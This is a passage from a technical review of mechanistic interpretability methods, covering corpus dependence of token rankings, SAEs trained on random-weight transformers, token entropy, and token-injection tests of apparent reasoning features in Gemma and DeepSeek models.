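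The trends that appeared in all four corpora were probably not coincidences. More than four fifths of them went the same way in every corpus, whereas only one in eight would by chance. BERT seems to have some directions that are tied to the same words across corpora, but one corpus isn't enough to identify them.

### A token's mean is an average over contexts

Averaging over all occurrences of a token makes a ranking less sensitive to a few strange sentences than a top ten is. It doesn't remove the dependence on the corpus. Suppose one sorts the occurrences of token $t$ by kind of context $c$. In corpus $D$, the token's mean activation is then

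$$\bar f_D(t) = \sum_c q_D(c\mid t)\,\bar f(t,c)$$

where $q_D(c\mid t)$ is the share of the token's occurrences that are in context $c$, and $\bar f(t,c)$ is the feature's average activation on them. If $c$ is the entire preceding text, the model and the SAE determine $\bar f(t,c)$ completely. Any difference between two corpora must then come from the shares.

Take an invented feature with an activation of 8 on *bank* in financial text and 0 on *bank* in texts about rivers. In a corpus of business news, 380 of 400 occurrences of *bank* are financial. In a corpus of canoeing guides, only 20 of 400 are. The two means are

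$$0.95\times 8 + 0.05\times 0 = 7.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.05\times 8 + 0.95\times 0 = 0.4$$

The rankings can differ between the two corpora without any change in the feature. If its mean on *loan* is 5 in both, *bank* ranks above *loan* in the news and far below it in the guides. If *loan* appears fewer than five times in the guides, it may not make that list at all.

The standard error doesn't measure how much a token's mean activation differs between corpora. For *bank* in the news corpus it is about 0.09, yet the mean in the other corpus is 7.2 lower. More business news would only make the estimate of 7.6 more precise. Frequency thresholds and shrinkage don't help either, since *bank* is common in both corpora.

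Researchers can also misread a feature when the same token tops both lists. Suppose a second feature has an activation of 8 on *bank* in financial text and 6 on *bank* near rivers, and is also active on related words in both. Its list might be *bank*, *loan*, *deposit* in the news and *bank*, *mud*, *ferry* in the guides. A researcher who saw only the first list would call it a finance feature, and one who saw only the second would call it a river feature, much as with neuron 221.

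Single-token detectors are the exception, because a feature that has the same activation on *weather* in every context has the same mean on it in every corpus. If a token's mean changes between corpora by more than sampling noise can explain, the feature must depend on context. An unchanged mean doesn't show that the feature is independent of context, since the token's different contexts may happen to occur in similar proportions in both corpora.

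### Different reasoning datasets select different features

The corpus also affects which features a researcher studies. Ma and colleagues picked the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text, once using the maths problems in s1K-1.1 and once using General Inquiry, a dataset of questions from many fields with written-out reasoning. They compared the two selections in three layers of each of two Gemma-3 models, using the Jaccard similarity, the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both selections.

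| Model | Layer | Shared features | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 17 | 27 | 0.156 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22 | 32 | 0.190 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 27 | 12 | 0.064 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17 | 11 | 0.058 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22 | 16 | 0.087 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27 | 13 | 0.070 |

The overlap is low for features that are all supposed to be about reasoning, but it is far above chance. Two random selections of 100 out of 16,384 features would share 0.6 features on average. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because many features near the cut-off could have similar scores. Comparing two halves of s1K-1.1 in the same way would show how much of it is noise.

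These numbers measure which features get selected, not whether a given feature's top tokens change between datasets. A feature could have the same top tokens in both datasets and be selected in only one, for example because the word that activates it most is common in maths solutions and rare elsewhere. Token concentration was higher on General Inquiry for every model and layer in the main experiments. In layer 17 of Gemma-3-4B, the mean was 0.64 on General Inquiry and 0.40 on s1K-1.1. But the two averages cover mostly different features, so they don't show that any one feature is more concentrated in one dataset than in the other.

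### Repeating the test on SAE features

The closest thing to a repeat of the BERT study on SAEs is *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, in which van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) took features from two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and used four corpora: the Pile, C4 (both large general collections), Wikipedia and computer code from GitHub. They had a language model explain each feature and scored the explanations by correlation, as Bills and colleagues had done for GPT-2's neurons. (They used three other scores as well.)

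The average score hardly depended on the corpus, but the scores of individual features did. Van der Ben and colleagues computed the share of the variance in scores that came from stable differences between features. This share would be 1 if every feature kept its score when the corpus changed, but it was 0.03 for Pythia-160M and 0.16 for Apertus-8B. A feature that seemed easy to explain on Wikipedia was therefore not much more likely than other features to seem easy to explain on GitHub.

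Drawing new examples from the same corpus was at least as disruptive as changing the corpus. The corresponding values were slightly below zero for both models. Most of the instability may therefore be sampling noise. The researchers suspect noise even for the change from the Pile to C4, because they consider both to be general web text. The Pile also contains a lot of code and scientific papers, which weakens that argument a little. By automatic measures, the wording of the explanations stayed similar across all conditions, so this experiment doesn't show SAE features switching from one pattern to another as neuron 221 did.

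Another way to run the test is to keep the meaning fixed and change only the form of the text. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) did this with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic script, and either can be converted into the other letter by letter. Karne chose SAE features of Gemma-3-27B that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and had a published label describing content, such as "Olympic athletes". In layer 53, these features were off for 7% of English paraphrases, 26% of the Serbian sentences in Latin script and 35% of the same sentences in Cyrillic.

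The comparison with English is somewhat unfair, because a feature had to be active on the English original to be included, but the comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem. The test also looked only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that was active earlier in the sentence counted as off. Still, something other than meaning must explain the gap between the scripts, and Karne suspects that the model saw less Cyrillic Serbian in training. A token ranking from an English corpus could not show any of this, because the corpus has no Serbian tokens.

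A feature can also show the same pattern in two corpora. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one feature of Llama-3.1-8B that seemed to respond to unsupported claims in RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on supplied documents. Its strongest activations in 10,000 samples of ordinary chatbot conversations fitted the same description. However, this is only one example, and whoever read the second set of samples presumably knew what pattern to expect, unlike the annotators of BERT's neurons.

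### What a second corpus can settle

Before comparing two corpora, one needs to know how much a list varies within each. For image models, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw 100 new datasets from the original one, with replacement, and explain the neuron again for each. They then report not one explanation but the set of most frequent ones that together cover at least 95 of the 100 runs. For token rankings, one could resample whole documents in the same way and see which tokens stay near the top. This measures only sampling noise, since resampling a corpus that has no river texts can't add any.

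Once that noise is measured, a second corpus can show that a label is too narrow. If neuron 221 is as active on sentences about dated events as on questions about songs, "song titles" is wrong or at least incomplete. This comparison has to include the strength of the activations, because every corpus has a top ten, even if nothing in it activates the neuron strongly. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared pairs of corpora, the activation ranges of the two top tens overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every top sentence from one corpus activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other. Merging the two corpora in those cases would hide the difference, because all ten top sentences would come from the same corpus.

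Agreement between corpora is weaker evidence, because both may lack the same kinds of text. Two of the four corpora in the BERT study came from Wikipedia, for example. Similarly, a feature's list might begin with *wait* in both s1K-1.1 and General Inquiry. Both datasets consist of written-out reasoning, so a third dataset of this kind would probably produce the same list without showing whether the feature detects the word or a change of mind. Telling these apart requires text where *wait* occurs without any reasoning, or where someone reconsiders without using the word.

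## Token entropy in trained and random transformers

If a feature's list consists of forms of *weather* in every corpus, the feature very probably responds to that word. But the model may not have had to learn anything for this to happen. One way to find out is to train an SAE on an untrained model and see whether the SAE's features have equally clean lists.

### SAEs on models with random weights

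Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of the models:

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights | Token entropy of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned | Rises with depth |
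| Step 0 | Random, from before training | Random, from before training | Mostly lower than in the trained model |
| Re-randomised | New random values | New random values | Mostly lower than in the trained model |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | Learned | New random values | Mostly lower than in the trained model |
| Noise control | Fresh noise at every occurrence | Learned | High in all layers |

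The re-randomised versions replace each trained weight matrix with values drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, which preserves the typical size of the weights but no other learned structure. In the noise control, two occurrences of *bank* get unrelated embeddings, so nothing in the model's input identifies them as the same word.

These TopK SAEs kept the 32 highest activations at each position and set the rest to zero. Each had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, and was trained on 100 million tokens from RedPajama, a large text collection. Heap and colleagues drew 100 random features from each SAE, and Llama-3.1-70B wrote an explanation for each feature from its top-activating examples. They scored the explanations with fuzzing, a test in which a language model is given a text with some tokens marked and judges from the explanation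 whether the feature is active on them. The score is the chance that a correctly marked example gets a higher rating than a wrongly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to 0.5. In the smallest models, the random versions scored worse than the trained ones. Changing the number of features, or training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text, made little difference. The study first appeared in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title is more careful, because the experiment tests the scores.

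In 2023, Bricken and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a one-layer model. With random weights, the SAE still had many single-token features, such as one for *nature*, but the researchers could make little sense of the others. Explanation scores did differ between the random and trained models.

### Where the two kinds of model differ

Token entropy, which measures how widely a feature's activation spreads over tokens, distinguished trained from random models better than the explanation scores did. It rose from layer to layer in trained models, but in random models it was mostly lower and showed no such rise, so even features in deep layers tended to be active on only one or a few tokens.

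Heap and colleagues show three randomly chosen features for each version of the largest model, with three top examples per feature. For all nine features from random models, the three examples share a token, though its meaning can differ between them. One feature is active on *Stark* in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Another is active on *lat* in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov", and a third on *Christian* both in the name of Hans Christian Andersen and in "Christian leaders".

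The written explanations of these features are often poor. Llama described the *Stark* feature as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something, but a ranking with *Stark* at the top would have been shorter and more accurate.

In random models, features with higher entropy generally had lower explanation scores, which makes sense if the only thing to explain about a feature is which token activates it. This relation was weaker in the trained model, where some features had both high entropy and high scores. These features were active on many different tokens, but an explanation could still predict where they were active. They are the best candidates for something the model learned, and an average score over 100 features hides them.

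### How a random network gets single-token features

A random network can have single-token features because each token has the same embedding every time it appears. If the embeddings are random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, the dot product of two of them is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 dimensions, so this is $1/64$, or about 0.016, and the embeddings are nearly perpendicular to each other.

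Write the residual stream at a position with token $t$ as $x = e_t + c$, where $e_t$ is the embedding and $c$ is everything the layers have added. A feature whose encoder vector equals the embedding of *Stark* then computes

$$e_{\text{Stark}}\cdot x = e_{\text{Stark}}\cdot e_t + e_{\text{Stark}}\cdot c$$

The first term is 1 on *Stark* and about 0.016 in size on any other token. If $c$ points in a random direction and is five times as long as the embedding, the second term is typically about 0.08. A threshold of 0.5 would separate *Stark* from all other tokens almost perfectly, even though none of the model's weights have anything to do with the word.

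The SAE also has enough capacity for many such features. In Pythia-6.9B it has 262,144 features, about five for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. A feature for *Stark* improves the reconstruction wherever the token occurs, so training favors such a feature. In the noise control, *Stark* has no fixed vector, so a feature for it would not improve the reconstruction.

This account may also explain why entropy stays low in the deeper layers of a random model. A trained model can learn to remove the current token's embedding, as the OPT neurons that suppress the token that activates them seem to do, but random layers would do so only by accident.

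Heap and colleagues give a more general version of the argument. Suppose the input is $x = Dz$ plus a little noise, where only a few entries of $z$ are nonzero at a time. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $(WD)z$ plus noise, so $z$ is unchanged and the columns of $WD$ are the new directions. A random network might also add sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network with one hidden layer, SAEs could reconstruct the outputs more sparsely than the inputs. They leave open whether preserving or adding sparse structure matters more in transformers.

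### Low entropy without learning, high entropy without a concept

A list containing only *Stark* is therefore not evidence for or against learning, since trained models have single-token features too. Lists of related tokens, such as *he*, *him* and *himself* for the OPT neuron, are more informative. In a fully random model, the embeddings of these three words have no more in common than those of any other three, so a feature for exactly this group would be very unlikely.

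High entropy does not prove that a feature represents an abstract concept either. The noise control's features have high entropy in every layer because they cannot track token identity, so they activate on many different words. Their low explanation scores show that they contain little to explain.

A feature can have high entropy even if it responds to a simple pattern. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) distinguishes stable features, which recur when an SAE is retrained from a different random starting point, from unstable ones, which don't. Both groups contain a low-entropy cluster and a high-entropy cluster. Stable features range from single words at low entropy to concepts that many different words can express at high entropy, while unstable features range from punctuation to fragments of words. A fragment can occur in many tokens, so a feature that responds to it may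 look abstract if judged by entropy alone.

Position can have the same effect. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, examined 25 features that seemed to help a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. Twenty-one were active almost exclusively at the first position of the undisguised request. If requests begin with many different words, such a feature will have high token entropy without detecting anything harmful.

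Another problem is that Heap and colleagues computed entropy only from the top-activating examples they used for the explanations. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on each of 50 occurrences of *Christian* and an activation of 3 on one occurrence each of 1,000 other tokens. If the top examples contain only *Christian*, their entropy is 0, but the entropy over all positions is about 9.1 bits because six sevenths of the activation mass falls on the other tokens. The number of examples also limits entropy. With 40 examples and one active token in each, it cannot exceed $\log_2 40$, or about 5.3 bits.

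The comparison between trained and random models is still fair, since the researchers treated both the same way. But it covers only the features' strongest activations, and the *Stark* feature may well activate more weakly on unrelated words. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* avoids this problem by counting every position where a feature is active.

Lin and colleagues propose a measure that deals with context directly. For a feature with activation $f$ at some position, they compute how sensitive $f$ is to the embedding $e_j$ at each position $j$ up to and including that one, and turn the results into shares:

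$$p_j = \frac{\lVert \partial f/\partial e_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{k}\lVert \partial f/\partial e_k\rVert^2}$$

The entropy of these shares is the feature's nonlocality, which is low if the activation depends on one position and high if it depends on many. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a detector of the name *Robert* has a nonlocality near zero, while a feature for expressions of uncertainty reaches 5.0 bits, out of a possible 7 for 128 positions. Nonlocality could be high even for a feature that is active on a single token, such as *the* in mathematical prose. It doesn't measure what information the feature uses from the positions it depends on.

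### Why layer profiles differ between studies

The rise in Pythia's token entropy fits the common view that features become more abstract with depth. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports the same trend in a model that processes patient records, where tokens stand for items such as laboratory results and medications. In layer 0, 45.7% of the model's features were active on a single type of token. By layer 6, the average feature was active on 29.9 types.

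Ma and colleagues found a different profile in Gemma-3-4B. On the maths solutions in s1K-1.1, token concentration was lowest and normalised entropy highest in the middle layers, and activation fell on fewer tokens towards the first and last layers. They attribute this pattern to early layers processing individual words and late layers specialising in predicting the next token. They report similar trends in other models, and used them as a reason to look for reasoning features in the middle and later layers.

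The second half of that explanation needs an extra step, because concentration is measured over the tokens on which a feature is active, not the ones it predicts. The missing step may be that the next token often depends heavily on the current one. For example, a late feature that promotes *of* might be active mostly on *instead*, *because* and *out*, which would give it high concentration even though it predicts the next token.

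If so, late features could still depend on a lot of context. Lin and colleagues found that nonlocality in Gemma-2-2B rises until about the middle layers and then levels off, as it does in the other models they tested. A late feature may be active on only a few tokens, with earlier words determining which occurrences of those tokens activate it. This is tentative, because neither study measured both quantities on the same features.

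The disagreement with Pythia may also come from differences in measurement. Heap and colleagues used top examples from general text, while Ma and colleagues used whole activation distributions from short pieces of reasoning, where a few words recur constantly. Heap and colleagues also trained SAEs on only every fourth layer of Pythia-6.9B, ending at layer 28. The model's last layer is layer 31, so a drop confined to the last three layers would not appear in those results.

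The SAEs also differ in size, with 16,384 features per layer for Gemma-3-4B, a sixteenth of the number for Pythia-6.9B. The type of SAE can change the apparent number of token features too. Using the same activation-based criteria, Cho and colleagues found that single-token features were 46 times rarer in LlamaScope's SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B than in GemmaScope's for Gemma-2-9B. The models differ as well, but Cho and colleagues attribute LlamaScope's near-zero count to a conversion of its activation function that changed the distribution of activations. A layer profile therefore depends on the SAEs and the text as well as the model. Running both entropy measures on the same SAEs and corpus would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models.

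### Random parts inside the SAE

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder's vectors, so training could change only the decoder and each feature's threshold. In the third, the "soft-frozen" baseline, the decoder's directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

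For one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, explanations of soft-frozen features scored 0.88, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE and 0.5 for guessing. On a test of whether editing features changes one fact and leaves others alone, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.73 and the fully trained one 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They stress that they are criticizing the evaluations, not rejecting SAEs.

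Their word for these results, "match", is a little strong. Across their models and baselines, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction accuracy, 21 of 30 tests of how well a single feature identifies a concept, and 20 of 30 editing tests. The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds, because its features can still learn a great deal. A feature with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 to another direction perpendicular to the starting one. That is far above the cosine of about 0.02 that two random directions typically have in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions.

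For token rankings, the most relevant baseline is the one with a frozen encoder, because the encoder determines where a feature is active. This baseline did much worse on explanations: only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. That is still a sizeable share for features that respond to random directions, and Bolukbasi and colleagues also found clear patterns for random directions in BERT. The language model here was trained, so nearby internal states presumably had words or topics in common, and even a random direction can pick out a group of them.

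Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial vectors generated from 3,200 known directions, some of which occurred far more often than others. Four types of SAE each accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, which Heap and colleagues used, recovered 43%. On Gemma-2-2B, however, TopK SAEs with frozen parts again came close to fully trained ones. If SAEs for language models also mainly recover what is frequent, common tokens will get their own features more readily than rare concepts, and a sample of clean token lists will make the model look simpler than it is.

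## Injecting top-ranked tokens into unrelated text

If *wait* ranks highest for a feature, that suggests the word activates it. To test this, a researcher can insert *wait* into text that doesn't involve reconsidering anything and measure the feature's activation again. Ma and colleagues ran this test, called token injection, on features that seemed to be about reasoning, and presented the results at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

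### Choosing the candidates

They started with 1,000 reasoning texts, from either s1K-1.1 or General Inquiry, and 1,000 ordinary texts from the Pile. For each feature, they kept only the highest activation in each text and compared the two groups using Cohen's d:

$$d = \frac{m_R - m_O}{\sqrt{(s_R^2 + s_O^2)/2}}$$

Here $m_R$ and $m_O$ are the average activations for reasoning and ordinary texts, and $s_R$ and $s_O$ are the standard deviations. If $d$ is 1, the averages are one standard deviation apart.

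A feature qualified if its $d$ was at least 0.3, the difference was significant after a correction for the number of features, and a random reasoning text had a higher activation than a random ordinary text at least 60% of the time. The 100 qualifying features with the highest $d$ were selected. The significance test hardly matters, because with 1,000 texts per group, a $d$ of 0.3 gives a test statistic of about 6.7, and the correction for 16,384 features requires only about 5.

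This procedure can easily select a feature that detects a single word. Suppose a feature has an activation of 8 on every *wait* and is off otherwise, and the word occurs in 40% of reasoning texts and 5% of ordinary ones. The two averages are then 3.2 and 0.4, the pooled standard deviation is about 3.0, and $d$ is about 0.92, which would make the feature a strong candidate. A feature that detected actual reconsideration might get the same score, so another test is needed to distinguish them.

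Ma and colleagues repeated the selection for 14 main configurations, each with one model, one layer and one reasoning dataset. They used layers 17, 22 and 27 of Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-4B, and layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on R1's output.

### Eight ways to insert tokens

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues ranked tokens, bigrams and trigrams by mean activation and inserted some of the top entries into ordinary texts. In four of their eight strategies, they used three of the feature's top ten tokens, which they put at the front of the text, scattered through it, substituted for existing tokens or inserted as a comma-separated list. In two more they inserted two bigrams from the top 20, and in the last two they inserted one trigram from the top ten. With the bigrams and trigrams, they also tried to preserve some local context.

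Injecting the tokens *wait*, *but* and *let* into a cake recipe can produce sentences that no one would write. The first strategy might give "wait but let Fold the egg whites into the batter", and scattering the tokens might give "Fold wait the egg whites but into the let batter".

They compared 500 injected texts with 500 unmodified ones, again using Cohen's $d$, and classified each feature by the strategy that gave the largest $d$. The last column below, which is not from the study, shows the minimum share of texts in which injection must turn the feature on for it to reach each class, assuming the feature is off in all unmodified texts.

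| Class | Cohen's d | Required p-value | Smallest share of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | At least 0.8 | Below 0.01 | 24% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | Below 0.01 | 11% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | Below 0.05 | 2% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | – | – |

To get these shares, suppose injection turns the feature on at strength $s$ in a share $q$ of the texts. The injected texts have mean $qs$ and variance $s^2q(1-q)$, and the unmodified texts have mean and variance zero. Then

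$$d = \frac{qs}{\sqrt{s^2q(1-q)/2}} = \sqrt{\frac{2q}{1-q}}$$

Setting $d$ to 0.8 gives a $q$ of about 0.24. If the strength varies from text to text, $q$ has to be larger.

So a feature can count as token-driven even if the tokens fail to activate it in three quarters of the texts. This may be reasonable, because the texts don't all receive the same tokens. If only one of the top ten tokens activates the feature, and the researchers draw three at random for each text, that token will be in 30% of the texts and $d$ will be about 0.93. The test can therefore find a token-driven feature even if nine of its top ten tokens ranked highly by chance. It is more likely to miss a feature that responds to phrases. If only one of the top ten trigrams activates the feature, that trigram will be in 10% of the texts and $d$ will be about 0.47.

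### Results by model

In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the candidates were at least weakly token-driven. The other eight configurations add three models and two other ways of selecting features. Across all 22, the range is 43% to 96%, although the abstract gives it as 45% to 90%.

The average size of the effect also varied a lot. These averages use the best strategy for each feature:

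| Model | Layer | s1K-1.1 | General Inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 17 | 1.27 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 27 | 1.04 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17 | 1.40 | 1.08 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22 | 1.41 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27 | 1.47 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 19 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Middle | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Middle | 0.28 | 0.21 |

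Injecting a few tokens has a large effect on many Gemma-3 features. Three tokens make up less than 5% of a 64-token text, yet the average $d$ is above 1 in six of the twelve Gemma-3 configurations. In the Gemma-2 models, the averages are barely above the threshold for a weak effect.

The headline percentages hide this difference because they count weak effects along with strong ones. The classes for the other three models make it visible:

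| Model and dataset | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, s1K-1.1 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, General Inquiry | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Gemma-2-9B, s1K-1.1 (78 features) | 6 | 7 | 23 | 42 |
| Gemma-2-9B, General Inquiry | 6 | 4 | 33 | 57 |
| Gemma-2-2B, s1K-1.1 | 2 | 18 | 36 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-2B, General Inquiry | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

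On s1K-1.1, 56% of the Gemma-2-2B candidates responded to injection, but only 2% were token-driven in the strict sense. Part of the contrast with Gemma-3 may come from the choice of layer, because Ma and colleagues picked the Gemma-2 layers for their low token concentration. The two generations also have different SAEs.

How the candidates are selected seems to matter less. Ma and colleagues also ranked the features in layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B by how much more often they were active in reasoning texts than in ordinary ones. Of the top 100 features on s1K-1.1, 96 responded to injection, which is the upper end of the full range.

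Lin and colleagues reran the procedure on the DeepSeek model and got 46 token-driven, 12 partially token-driven, 21 weakly token-driven and 21 context-dependent features. These counts nearly match the first row of the table above, so other researchers can reproduce the overall proportions.

Comparisons between individual layers are less reliable. Between the first version of the study and the latest, the average $d$ in layer 27 of Gemma-3-12B on General Inquiry fell from 1.66 to 0.70, while in layer 27 of Gemma-3-4B on s1K-1.1 it rose from 0.75 to 1.47. The DeepSeek averages did not change. Large effects are common in both versions, but they occur in different combinations of model, layer and dataset.

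### How much could be chance

With 500 texts per group, few features could have passed by luck, even though each was judged by the best of eight results. If injection has no effect, the measured $d$ has a standard error of about $\sqrt{2/500}$, or 0.063. The largest of eight independent results would then average about 0.09, well below the 0.2 needed for the weakest class. The chance that at least one of the eight reaches 0.2, so that the feature is misclassified, is about 0.6%.

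The classification depends almost entirely on effect size. The minimum effect size, a $d$ of 0.2, corresponds to a test statistic of about 3.2 and a p-value of about 0.002, so practically any feature that reaches it also meets the significance condition.

Only the best of the eight ways of inserting a feature's top tokens counts, so a feature is token-driven if at least one works, even if the other seven fail. Calling a feature token-driven is therefore a weaker claim than saying its top tokens activate it wherever they appear.

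### Would any out-of-place token do?

The comparison with unmodified text has a more serious weakness, because injection disrupts the text as well as adding particular tokens. A feature that responds to sudden changes of subject, broken grammar or lists of unconnected words would be more active if either *wait* or *carburettor* were inserted into the middle of a cake recipe.

The obvious control is to insert random tokens, or tokens from the bottom of the feature's ranking, in the same way. Ma and colleagues describe no such control, and their baseline is ordinary texts with no insertions. Lin and colleagues kept this design when they reran the test.

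A fair control would use tokens that are about as common as the top-ranked ones but have a mean activation near zero. It would also try all eight strategies and keep the best result, so that both sets of tokens get the same number of attempts. The difference between the two values of $d$ would then be due to the choice of tokens.

A second control could insert the top tokens of a different candidate feature. If *however* activates a feature whose own top token is *wait*, that feature may respond to a style of writing rather than to particular words.

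Even without these controls, some results suggest that disruption is not the main explanation. If any odd token could activate any candidate, no candidates would be context-dependent, but between 10% and 55% of them are in the main configurations. Disruption also had little effect on the Gemma-2 candidates, although Ma and colleagues inserted tokens in the same ways. Disruption could still matter for some kinds of feature, or more in some models than in others.

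Lin and colleagues provide independent evidence that injection measures something about how a feature works. They computed each candidate's nonlocality, which is high if many positions in the text influence its activation. They did this on naturally occurring text, without inserting tokens. In four layers of the DeepSeek model, features with larger injection effects had lower nonlocality, with rank correlations between −0.39 and −0.46. When one token-driven and one context-dependent feature were picked at random, the context-dependent one had higher nonlocality 73% to 84% of the time.

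If injection only measured sensitivity to disruption, there would be no obvious reason for this relation, so the large effects probably depend on the tokens in most cases. The weak effects could easily come from disruption, and most of the Gemma-2 features that responded showed only weak effects.

Token-driven and context-dependent features also differ less in nonlocality than their names suggest. In layer 19, token-driven features averaged 4.38 bits and context-dependent ones 4.68, which would correspond to about 21 and 26 positions if all the influential positions mattered equally. A typical token-driven feature is therefore very different from the detector of the name *Robert*, whose nonlocality is close to zero. A few tokens can raise the typical feature's activation, but it also varies with a good deal of context.

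### Tokens at the front of the text

In layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B on s1K-1.1, putting tokens at the front of the text was the best strategy for 69.7% of features. If all eight strategies worked equally well, each would be best for about 12.5%. Ma and colleagues conclude that the tokens' presence alone is usually enough to activate a feature. But language models process the start of a text differently from the rest, so the position may have helped.

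The first position is the most extreme case. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the residual stream vector is generally more than ten times as long there as at other positions. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), this happens in nearly all the models tested, whatever token comes first. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention block applies the same linear transformation to it in every text. This pushes the internal state towards a direction that the feed-forward block amplifies enormously. Full stops and line breaks can reach a similar state, so inserting punctuation may also have effects largely unrelated to its meaning.

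The injected tokens probably came second in the input, which matters because a token in the first position might activate a feature for that reason alone. Gemma and Llama models normally receive a special token at the start of every input, and it appears in some of the example texts that Ma and colleagues print. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that models always trained with such a token use it as an attention sink, which later positions can attend to without mixing in more information. Removing the special token removes the sink. While it is present, the extreme state should therefore belong to it and not to *wait*.

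The next few positions are still unusual. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced Google's SAEs for Gemma 2, measured reconstruction error by position in the middle layer of Gemma-2-9B. The error was close to zero at the beginning and rose rapidly over the first few tokens, probably because the internal state there contains less information from context. An early token's state is therefore close to the one it would have with almost no text before it, as when the token is run alone. Dooms and Wilhelm found that lone tokens can activate most of the features in an SAE for GPT-2 Small.

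Putting a token at the front of a text can also supply context the feature needs. Suppose a feature is active on *Okay* at the beginning of a text, where the word usually appears in R1's reasoning traces, but not in the middle. Adding *Okay* to the front of a recipe would activate the feature, which would then count as token-driven even though it also depends on the word's position.

Repeating the test with the same tokens at position 30 would separate these explanations. The strategy that scatters tokens through the text is similar to this test, so comparing its $d$ with that of the first strategy for each feature would also help. Recording where the feature becomes active would help too, because an inserted token can affect every position after it, and comparing whole texts doesn't show whether the feature turned on at *wait* or twenty tokens later.

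### The mean matches reasoning text, the median does not

Ma and colleagues also compared the sizes of the activations for Gemma-3-12B in layer 22 on s1K-1.1, using the best strategy for each feature:

| Texts | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unmodified | 416.5 | 26.2 | 1,366.8 |
| Ordinary, injected | 549.8 | 68.5 | 1,971.5 |
| Reasoning | 558.3 | 144.2 | 2,010.3 |

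They write that injection raises activation to the level seen in reasoning text. This is nearly true of the mean and the 90th percentile, where injection closes 94% of the gap between ordinary and reasoning text. But it closes only 36% of the gap in the median, leaving the median at less than half that of reasoning text.

The activations are extremely uneven. The mean for unmodified text is 16 times the median, and the standard deviation is above 1,100 in all three groups. Ma and colleagues average each feature over the texts and then average over the features, so a few features with very large activations can determine the mean. Injection seems to restore some of these large activations fully, but the typical feature only about a third of the way.

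One way to avoid this would be to compute the share of the gap that injection closes for each feature and report the median. A feature that goes from 10 to 20 would then count as much as one that goes from 1,000 to 2,000. Cohen's $d$ also puts features on a common scale, but it compares injected text with ordinary text, so a feature can have a large $d$ and still be much less active in injected text than in reasoning.

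### Token concentration does not predict the injection results

Candidates with high token concentration should show large injection effects, because if most of a feature's activation falls on a few tokens, inserting those tokens should turn it on.

The averages for the 14 main configurations don't show this. By this reference's calculation from the published tables, the correlation between mean concentration and the share of token-driven features is about −0.3. It is about +0.5 for the seven s1K-1.1 configurations and −0.4 for the seven General Inquiry ones. None of these values is distinguishable from zero. With seven configurations, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.5 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9. Even that interval assumes the configurations are independent, although several share a model.

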